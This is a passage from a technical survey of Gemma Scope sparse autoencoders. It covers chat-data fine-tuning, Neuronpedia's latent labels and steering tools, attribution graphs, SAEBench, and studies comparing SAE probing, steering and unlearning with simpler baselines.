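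These results affect how to interpret DeepMind's comparison. DeepMind trained its chat SAEs on web documents formatted as user messages, with no replies from a chat model. The base SAEs nearly matched them, which shows that chat tuning changed Gemma 2's activations on such text little in ways that affect the loss. It doesn't show how base SAEs compare with SAEs trained on real conversations.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) made that comparison at five layers of a Gemma 2 chat model by fine-tuning Gemma Scope SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M. On the model's replies, the original SAEs had a delta loss of 0.13 to 0.18, and the fine-tuned ones 0.02 to 0.04. The paper calls this difference slight, which is true of the share of loss "recovered" (at least 98 per cent for both), but nearly any residual-stream SAE scores well on that measure. The fine-tuned SAEs also reconstructed the refusal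 direction better, with a cosine similarity to the true direction of 0.98, against 0.86 for the originals. At 0.86, the reconstruction misses about a quarter of the direction's squared length even after rescaling, compared with 4 per cent at 0.98.

### How to train an SAE for a chat model

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind wondered whether their chat SAEs had done poorly in a test of detecting harmful requests because the training data lacked real replies. To address this, they tried training new SAEs from scratch on chat data only and fine-tuning the existing Gemma Scope SAEs on chat data.

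They also varied the fine-tuning in several ways:

- They started from the base SAEs or from the original chat SAEs.
- They started from a checkpoint before the end of the original training, so that the total number of steps matched that of an SAE trained from scratch.
- They reset a random share of the latents before fine-tuning. The idea was that every latent in a finished SAE already has a job, which might leave none free for concepts specific to chat.
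- They mixed in some of the prompts from the harmful-request test.

Both remedies improved on the released SAEs in that test because each trained the SAE on real replies at some point. The choice of remedy and the variations in fine-tuning made little systematic difference, though Smith and colleagues say the test may have been too noisy to reveal smaller effects.

The team also scored latents with automated interpretability, weighting each score by how often the latent fires so that latents common in chat counted for more. Fine-tuning from the base SAEs gave slightly better scores than fine-tuning from the original chat SAEs, as long as no latents were reset. Resetting latents still improved results on the test, but it could push the interpretability scores below those of the original chat SAEs. Smith and colleagues think this may be because the fine-tuning was short, so the new latents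 had much less training than the ones they replaced.

They recommend taking an SAE trained on pretraining data and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data. This requires the least compute of the options they tried, and a research group can do it without DeepMind's computing resources.

Many researchers still use base SAEs unchanged on chat models. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) applies a 16K base SAE to layer 20 of the 9B chat model, although Gemma Scope has a chat SAE of the same width at that layer. This choice is defensible because the two were so similar in DeepMind's test. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how models represent negation, uses chat-trained SAEs for Gemma 3 but has only base SAEs for its Llama and Qwen chat models. It therefore also steers the chat models with individual latents and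 checks whether their output changes. This gives direct evidence about those latents, which a reconstruction score cannot provide.

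## Neuronpedia, shared software and the research built on the release

The latents in a downloaded Gemma Scope SAE are numbered but not labeled, and finding out what each one responds to requires running Gemma 2 over a lot of text. Neuronpedia does this in advance and publishes the results on a web page for each latent.

### What Neuronpedia hosts

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It was at first a game in which players earned points for writing explanations of neurons, as Lin recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). He dropped the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers. By March 2025 the site covered 11 models and had more than 60 million latents and similar units, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. In early 2026 it had pages for more than 64 million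 latents across ten Gemma 3 models alone.

According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, its tools are free and need no setup or graphics processor (GPU). Visitors can search for latents by describing a concept, which returns the latents whose labels are closest in meaning, or by entering a passage, which returns the latents that fire most strongly on it. Other software can run the same searches through Neuronpedia's programming interface (API).

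These totals measure what is available and give little indication of how much people use it. Hugging Face, which distributes the weights, does not track downloads for the landing page of Google's *Gemma Scope 2*.

### One latent, from its page to steering

Neuronpedia has a page for latent 728 in the 16K residual-stream SAE at layer 21 of the 9B base model. The page lists the tokens whose scores the latent raises most, which are "Api" (1.23), "API" (1.22), "api" (1.16) and "APIs" (1.06). The tokens whose scores it lowers most include quotation marks, "over" and "money", none by more than 0.41. So this latent seems to make the model more likely to write "API".

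Lists like these normally come from multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final residual stream into a score for each token. This leaves out the 20 layers between layer 21 and the output, so the list won't show any effect the latent has through those layers.

Each latent's page on Neuronpedia also has the passages on which it fires most strongly, a chart of how often it fires, and a box for testing it on other text. A researcher testing latent 728 might enter a sentence about the American Petroleum Institute, also called the API. If the latent fires on that too, it probably responds to the letters "API" rather than to programming.

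Next to the test box is a button for steering. The visitor sets a strength, enters a prompt and gets two replies, one from the normal model and one from the steered model. Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes three ways to change the activation. Suppose the activation has a component of 30 along the latent's direction (an invented figure):

| Method | Effect on the activation | Strength | New component |
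|---|---|---|---|
| Simple additive (the default) | adds the direction, multiplied by the strength | 10 | 40 |
| Orthogonal decomposition | multiplies the component by the strength and leaves the rest alone | 0 | 0 |
| Projection cap | stops the component from exceeding the strength | 10 | 10 |

In the default method, a negative strength subtracts a fixed amount on every steered token, including those where the latent was inactive, so it is not the same as switching the latent off. With a strength of −50, a component of 30 becomes −20. Orthogonal decomposition with a strength of 0 comes closer to removing the latent.

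The documentation's example steers latent 3124 at layer 20 of the 2B model on the prompt "The most iconic structure on Earth is", with a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4. Since Gemma Scope's decoder directions have length 1, the vector added to the residual stream has length 154. Users can make 240 steering requests an hour, but only for models that Neuronpedia runs live. In December 2025, users could browse latents on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page but could not run live inference.

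Steering can show that a direction changes what the model writes. It is much weaker evidence that the model uses the direction that way without steering, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output. A careful experiment therefore also steers with random latents at the same strength.

### Where the labels mislead

A language model writes most of the labels on Neuronpedia. In one method, *np_max-act-logits*, the model receives the token on which the latent fires most strongly, 24 tokens of surrounding text, and the ten tokens whose scores the latent raises most. The resulting label describes the latent's strongest activations. Weaker activations may have a different meaning, and a label based only on the strongest ones can't reveal feature absorption.

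Different labelling models can also disagree. Neuronpedia has three labels for latent 10645 in the 16K SAE at layer 20 of the 9B chat model:

- "references to APIs and their related components, such as versions, methods, and endpoints", by GPT-4o mini
- "'api' followed by certain punctuation or words", by Gemini 2.0 Flash
- "api and related technical terms", by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

These labels are different hypotheses. If the first is right, the latent should fire on a sentence about endpoints that never uses the word "API", and if the second is right, it shouldn't. None of the three has a score, so the page gives no reason to prefer one.

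Some labels are too vague to test. Latent 5800 at layer 12 of the 2B model has the label "technical jargon and specific instructions related to coding and programming" on Neuronpedia, again with no score. That label would fit most of the text in a programming manual. An SAE with 16,384 latents presumably divides programming more finely, and Google's PAIR research group found that many of the latents in one 16K Gemma Scope SAE concerned code.

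Labels can also leave out a latent's effect on the model's output. Some latents fire just before a certain word because they help the model write it. A labelling model that is given only the preceding text may describe that text and miss the word. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, June 2025) introduced a method that also gives the labelling model the tokens a latent promotes, and is better at identifying such latents. Many older labels remain on the site.

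People can often write better explanations than a model. Players of the original game submitted more than 10,000 explanations of GPT-2 neurons, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 was an early labelling model and the players probably chose which neurons to explain, so the comparison doesn't apply directly to Gemma Scope. But reading the passages is still worth the time for a handful of latents that matter to an experiment. Users can also avoid the labels by searching with a passage instead of a description.

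### Software and teaching material

To work with an SAE from Neuronpedia in their own code, users need to know exactly which weights its page refers to. For the 16K MLP SAE at layer 10 of the 9B model, Neuronpedia lists the file path (for the version with an L0 of 114), the architecture, the length of text used (1,024 tokens) and the hook, "blocks.10.hook_mlp_out". A hook is a named point in the model where a program can read or replace the activation.

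Hook names of this form come from TransformerLens, a library that gives researchers access to the activations of common open models. SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs, can load the Gemma Scope SAEs and apply them at those points. The organisation behind Neuronpedia also maintains SAELens. DeepMind used its own tool, Mishax, for much of the research behind Gemma Scope and made it open source on the day of the release (Google DeepMind, 2024).

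Shared names and files make experiments easier to repeat. A researcher who reads activations one layer too early will still get numbers that look reasonable. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) avoids much of the ambiguity that can lead to such mistakes. For its Gemma 2 2B experiments, it states the release, the pattern of the file paths, and the exact versions of Python, PyTorch, TransformerLens and SAELens.

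Beginners can start with the browser demo that Lieberum and colleagues published with the release. It assumes no knowledge of interpretability. DeepMind's tutorial notebook then shows how to run an SAE in code. Wu's *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, from September 2024, reproduces and extends parts of that notebook using Stanford's pyvene library, and adds basic steering. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* links to the team's notebook for the second release, which runs in the browser on Google Colab. For tracing circuits, Neuronpedia points to "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", a two-part video series by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire.

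### Latents for names the model does not recognise

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, one of the first substantial studies to use the release, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated why a model sometimes invents facts and sometimes says it doesn't know. They looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and asked each model for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Next they recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name. A latent's score for detecting unknown names is

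$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of names in that group on which the latent fires. If a latent fires on 80 per cent of unknown players and 5 per cent of known ones, it scores 0.75 for players. If the same latent scores 0.40 for songs and more for cities and films, its overall score is 0.40, because Ferrando and colleagues rated each latent by its worst category. (These figures are invented.) They excluded latents that fired on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

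The best latents were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the top latent for unknown names fired on "Michael Joordan", on the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine" and on an invented player called Wilson Brown. "Wilson" and "Brown" are both common names, so the latent can't simply be detecting odd spellings.

The 2B model has 26 layers with at least 16,384 latents each, so the search covered over 400,000 candidates, and some would separate the two groups by luck. The team ran its steering tests on names held out from the search, which guards against this. It gave the chat model 100 questions about unknown names and added the latent's direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The 2B model refused nearly every question when the "unknown" latent was added. Refusals became slightly less common with the "known" latent, and the model made up an answer about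 Wilson Brown.

The steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream it joined. The team included ten random latents at the same strength for comparison. Removing the direction is a better test of what the model does normally. When Ferrando and colleagues altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse, so chat training had apparently repurposed an existing signal.

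They also found a plausible mechanism. Some attention heads in the later layers fetch facts from the position of the name, and they attend to known names more than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" latent reduced this attention even for known names. Steering had a much smaller effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the 2B model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the "known" latent pushed it only slightly further.

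The labels in this study are approximate, since a model can guess a fact about someone it doesn't know, or fail on the facts that the team checked. In the paper's best-known accuracy result, a latent that signals uncertainty separated the chat model's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The latent came from an SAE that Joseph Bloom had trained on the first-generation Gemma 2B, because Gemma Scope has no chat SAEs for the 2B model. The team saw a similar separation with Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 9B chat model.

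### How an attribution graph works

Ferrando and colleagues knew which concept they were looking for, whereas an attribution graph starts from a single prompt and shows which latents contributed to the answer and what made each one fire. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method and applied it to the company's own models. In 2025, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues published *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that applies the method to open models.

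Consider the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Gemma 2 2B gives "Austin" a probability of 44 per cent. The library builds the graph as follows:

1. It rewrites the output of every MLP as a sum of active transcoder latents, plus an error node for whatever the transcoder missed. The total is exactly what the MLP produced.
2. It fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on this prompt. Each latent's score is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
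3. It picks the outputs to explain, which are the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if those already account for 95 per cent of the probability.
4. Starting from each output and each latent, it works backwards to find the direct contribution of every earlier node. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
5. It removes nodes and edges with little influence on the outputs, since the full graph is too dense to read.

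As with transcoders in general, one latent's contribution to a later one is its activation times a weight. Here the weight also includes paths through attention, so it holds only for this prompt. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a latent for Texas receives 5 from the token "Dallas", 2.5 from an earlier latent for American cities and 0.5 from error nodes, and has a bias of −1. Its score is 7. Most of that comes from "Dallas", so the graph has a thick edge from "Dallas" to the Texas latent.

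Hanna and colleagues then read the passages for each remaining latent, labelled it, and grouped latents with similar roles, all by hand. They found a group for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then outputs its capital.

They then tested this by changing the latents. They had found a group of California latents in a graph for the same question about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 per cent. The large multipliers probably take the model outside its usual range, but it is hard to see why it would answer with California's capital if these latents didn't represent the states.

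Hanna and colleagues say they used their own transcoders for the Dallas test. These were cross-layer transcoders, each of which contributes to the outputs of all later MLPs. They used Gemma Scope's transcoders for a second example. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), the 2B model continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph had separate groups of latents for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish latents to −2 times their usual values, the model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This is weaker evidence than the Dallas result because it is a single sampled continuation, reported without probabilities.

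Graphs like these have several blind spots:

- Fixing the attention patterns means that the graph can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas" in the first place.
- If much of the influence passes through error nodes, an important part of the computation may be missing. Gemma Scope's transcoders reproduce MLP outputs less faithfully than its SAEs do, so this is a real concern here.
- Each graph covers one prompt. Nobody has a settled method for combining many graphs into an account of how the model does a task.
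- Labelling and grouping are manual, and a researcher who expects a Texas group may be too quick to find one.

For these reasons, a review by several research groups on Neuronpedia treats the graphs as hypotheses to test with interventions.

The library still made the method available to many more people. Transcoders often take up more memory than the model they describe, so the library loads their decoders from disk only when needed. People can then trace Gemma 2 2B on a GPU with about 15 gigabytes of memory, which Google Colab offers for free. On Neuronpedia, they need only a browser. When the tools came out in May 2025, the graphs for Gemma relied on Gemma Scope's transcoders, as Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges. Outsiders could thus use Anthropic's method with DeepMind's weights on an independent website and check the results on the same latents.

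### A shared benchmark

Researchers who propose a new SAE design need some way to compare it with older ones. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench for this, and its results on width and sparsity have already come up. It runs eight tests on each SAE:

| Question | Tests |
|---|---|
| Do single latents match known concepts? | sparse probing, feature absorption |
| Does a written label predict where a latent fires? | automated interpretability |
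| Does the reconstruction preserve the model's behaviour? | loss recovered |
| Do separate concepts have separate latents? | RAVEL, unlearning, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation |

In sparse probing, the benchmark picks the few latents whose average activation differs most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a classifier on those alone. If one latent is enough for high accuracy, the SAE has probably isolated the concept. Latents from every SAE did significantly better than the same number of raw residual-stream entries, which reached 65 per cent accuracy, but the SAEs' scores were too close together for the test to distinguish good designs from bad ones.

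Targeted probe perturbation sets the latents for one class to zero and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing over steering because steering can work with one or two latents even when a concept is spread over many, while zeroing removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all of its latents. By this reasoning, successful steering is weak evidence that a latent captures the whole concept.

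Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 of their own SAEs, covering seven designs, and also ran the benchmark on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16K to 1M latents. The designs differed most clearly on absorption and on removing unwanted associations. On these tests, hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka, which learn broad and specific concepts together, beat the others by 30 to 40 per cent. The designs ranked differently on reconstruction. The researchers chose not to combine the tests into an overall score, since any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide such trade-offs.

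Researchers also compare new SAE designs with Gemma Scope. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* evaluates Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of the 2B model, along with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, on 113 sparse-probing tasks. The comparison SAEs were trained on 50 million tokens, whereas Gemma Scope's were trained on at least 4 billion. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Karvonen and colleagues found that most of the improvement on many of their measures came within the first 50 million tokens. They warned that the slower gains afterwards might still matter, particularly for wide SAEs.

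### What a common standard costs

When many groups study the same model, they can mistake its quirks for general facts. In SAEBench, for example, Matryoshka SAEs were much better at removing unwanted associations on Gemma 2 2B, but this advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M, a far smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work, so they based their main conclusions on Gemma. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how the designs would rank on a third model.

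Ferrando and colleagues repeated their study on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from Llama Scope, and found similar latents. Steering had less effect on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B than on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model they tested, so the near-total refusal seen there is partly specific to that model.

A finding may also depend on which dictionary the researchers used. Ferrando and colleagues used the default sparsity level that Neuronpedia hosts for each layer. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, instead uses SAEs with 131,072 latents at all 42 layers of the 9B model, with an L0 of roughly 25 to 42. Both studies use Gemma Scope to examine hallucination in Gemma 2, but latents with the same number in the two studies generally do not correspond. A researcher comparing them would have to match latents by direction or by the text that activates them.

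Recent studies handle this better by deliberately varying the dictionary. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests machine-written labels across languages, scripts and rewordings, using Gemma Scope 2 at every layer of Gemma 3 27B. The main analysis uses SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20. The broad pattern held for other widths and sparsity levels, for the 1B and 12B models, and for Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. The way the latents were read did matter, since the test conditions separated cleanly from their baselines at the last token of a passage but not when the latents were averaged over the passage.

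*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines how unstable sets of active latents are. It covers SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, at two widths and every available sparsity level, as well as SAEs for GPT-2 small, Llama and Mistral. All the figures in its main text use Gemma Scope 2.

Reproducing a result with Llama Scope shows that it isn't peculiar to Gemma, but both collections consist of SAEs that trade reconstruction against sparsity, so they may share the same faults. Researchers could also check the result without an SAE. For example, they could find the direction for unknown names by subtracting the average activation on known names from the average on unknown ones, then test whether steering with it has the same effect.

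## Outside comparisons with simpler methods, 2024 to 2025

Anyone with the Gemma Scope weights can compare an SAE with a simpler method on the same activations. Researchers did this in 2024 and 2025 for three tasks: classifying text from a model's activations (probing), steering, and removing knowledge (unlearning). The simpler methods mostly did better. Some of the researchers also worked on Gemma Scope, including Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who co-wrote the probing study, and Conmy, who co-wrote the unlearning study.

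### Probing under difficult conditions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAEs help researchers train better classifiers. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an address is in Manhattan, and whether one sentence follows from another. They read the activations of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, on the last token of each text, and used Gemma Scope SAEs with 16K, 131K and 1M latents. At each width they used the SAE with the highest L0, because those gave the best probes.

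An ordinary linear probe on this model has to learn 3,584 weights, one for each entry of the activation vector. An SAE probe can use far fewer. As in SAEBench's sparse-probing test, Kantamneni and colleagues kept only the latents that differed most between the two classes, here 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression to those. If the SAE has already isolated the right concept, a few examples should be enough to find it. The SAE also loses information, so the team expected no advantage with plenty of clean data. They hoped for one in four harder regimes:

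- Data scarcity, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance, with positive examples making up anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the data.
- Label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Covariate shift, with test texts of a different kind from the training texts. For example, the team translated the test texts or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. This regime had eight tasks.

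The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main axes of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The measure was AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

With this many methods, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who can't see the test data. The researcher tries all five baselines, picks the one with the best AUC on validation data, and records its AUC on the test data. Then the researcher adds SAE probes to the list and repeats the process. The value of SAEs is the difference:

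$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from baselines and SAE probes}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from baselines})$$

This can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation set and 0.89 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87 (invented figures). The researcher switches to the SAE probe because of its higher validation score and loses 0.02 on the test set.

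With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the simulated researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, there was no meaningful average gain at any setting, although the researcher sometimes picked SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks. In the other two regimes, validation performance is a poor predictor of test performance, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both. The team replicated its core results on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs.

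One failure involved a latent described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 on French translations. When the team tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. It mainly detected the English phrase, though its description didn't mention this limitation.

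One weakness of the design is that it tests every task at layer 20, which was the best layer for the baselines. A concept may have a clean latent at some other layer. A probe on raw activations can compensate for a bad layer by combining hundreds of weak clues, but an SAE probe with 16 latents can't. I would be surprised if this explained the whole result, but it probably favors the baselines a little.

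A second benchmark gave similar results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts at each of four sites in the Gemma 2 2B and 9B chat models. Linear probes had an average AUC of 0.940, compared with 0.695 for Gemma Scope latents chosen by their Neuronpedia labels. Choosing the latents with labelled examples raised their average to 0.917, so most of the gap came from picking the wrong latents. But a classifier that only counted words scored almost as high, at 0.914.

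### Gains that vanished against better baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly saw encouraging results for SAEs, then found a simple method that matched them. In the clearest case, they followed up an October 2024 report from Anthropic that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons. Anthropic's team had used each latent's highest activation across all the tokens of a text, instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat the baselines in 19.6 per cent of cases, up from 2.2 per cent when both used only the last token.

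Anthropic's baseline had also taken the highest value of each entry of the activation vector across the text. This is a poor way to use raw activations, because their individual entries mostly don't mean anything. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns two directions, $q$ and $v$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

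Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The direction $q$ determines which tokens matter, and $v$ determines what the probe looks for in them. When this probe was included among the baselines, and both the SAE and baseline methods could use either one token or many, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent, from about twelve wins on 60 tasks to five.

A latent in the 1M SAE and logistic regression on the raw activations both picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the label were plainly ungrammatical. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted the label for a quarter of them.

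Another task was to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A single latent reached an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops. The dataset had a spurious correlation, with machine-written texts more likely to end in a full stop and human texts more likely to end in a space. A simple method was again enough to find this, since the logistic regression probe was most active on punctuation when the team ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text.

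These two cases are more favourable to SAEs than the main results. On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because one latent is less able to fit wrong labels. The team noticed both faults by looking at latents, whose labels and example passages were already on Neuronpedia. This was quicker than using a probe, even if a probe could also have revealed the faults.

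Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether newer SAE designs had helped. They built probes using eight kinds of SAE at layer 12 of the 2B model, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Later work has not overturned the probing result, and DeepMind's own test on harmful requests agreed with it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with Rakuten on detecting personal information. In its account of the project, it argues that probing evaluations may underrate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This criticism is fair for many benchmarks but applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested noisy labels and shifted data and found that logistic regression performed better than SAEs on both.

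### Steering and the AxBench scores

AxBench also tests steering, again on the chat models. It covers layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on the base model. For each concept, the steered model responds to ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues use five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result.

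A language model judges each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it is related to the instruction ($i$), and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

With the harmonic mean, one low rating sharply reduces the score. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. This matters because steering a model hard enough to force a concept into its response tends to make it ignore the instruction.

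| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Learned direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
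| Linear probe direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

In the prompting method, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction is placed before the user's request. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples. Difference in means steers with the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept. This third method beat the SAE at every site, though only narrowly at layer 31.

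Prompting has an advantage because Google trained these models to follow prompts. The comparison with difference in means is more damaging, because that method, like SAE steering, adds a single direction to the residual stream. However, the benchmark took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the SAE latents. If a label was wrong, the SAE had to steer with a latent that represented something else, while the other methods trained on 144 examples written to fit the label. Wu and colleagues say that bad labels partly explain the poor SAE scores.

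They tried to correct for this by choosing the latent that best separated the labelled examples. This nearly closed the gap in detection but slightly lowered the average steering score, to 0.157. So a latent that detects a concept well may not be good for making the model produce it.

### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) based their reply to AxBench on the difference between latents that mainly respond to what is in the text and latents that mainly push the model towards certain words. One latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary". When they turned it up in the middle of "She saw a", the model eventually wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 promotes "hair", and turning it up moderately produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

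Their selection rule measures the push directly. First, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. Then they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly, and find the best-placed of those 20 tokens in the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the output score is

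$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \;-\; \text{(the same quantity without steering)}$$

The output score is near 1 if the latent makes the model produce one of the words it promotes, and near 0 if it doesn't. It was 0.81 for the "hair" latent and 0.000005 for the "primary" latent. High scores were rare in the first half of the model and common in the last third. Few latents had both a high output score and a close match between the words they fire on and the words they promote.

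Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test on the 9B chat model, dropping latents with low output scores:

| SAE latents in the test | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's figures. But their own rerun already scored much higher than those figures before any selection. Relative to that rerun, the rule multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

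Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher starting point. The difference in scoring methods described in the two papers could also explain it. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over five responses and then take the harmonic mean. Averaging first can never lower a score and will often raise it. For example, if half the responses get ratings of 0, 2 and 2 and the other half get 2, 0 and 2, AxBench's method gives 0, while averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2 and a score of 1.2.

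This makes it hard to say whether SAEs now match the other methods. At layer 31, the selected latents scored 0.470, above ReFT-r1's 0.401, but Arad and colleagues took the ReFT-r1 figure from AxBench without rerunning it. Difference in means might have improved as much as the unselected latents did. The averages for selected latents also cover only the concepts that remained after selection. Steering towards a concept whose latent has a low output score still requires another method.

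Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fired throughout posts with a given tag and rarely elsewhere. They used SAEs with 131K latents at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B and steered the chat model. On several forums, the best-matched latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

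Part of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, since prompting also did better on these labels than on Neuronpedia's. But with the new labels, latents came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, whereas with Neuronpedia's they fell well short. This is good evidence that bad labels had held the SAEs back. The output score made only a modest difference once the labels were good. However, an SAE that needs labelled posts loses much of its appeal, which was that nobody had to supply labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and see its main use in research.

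Methods for choosing which latents to steer with are still changing. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best choice, and that adding split latents whose directions are similar to a probe's can help. AxBench's low scores for SAEs now look too pessimistic, but its ranking of prompting above SAEs has held up.

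### Removing knowledge of biology

Unlearning means removing some of a model's knowledge, ideally without harming anything else. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their main comparison used the Gemma 2 2B chat model and the 16K Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of about 59. They tested unlearning on the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Guessing gets a quarter of these right, so they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

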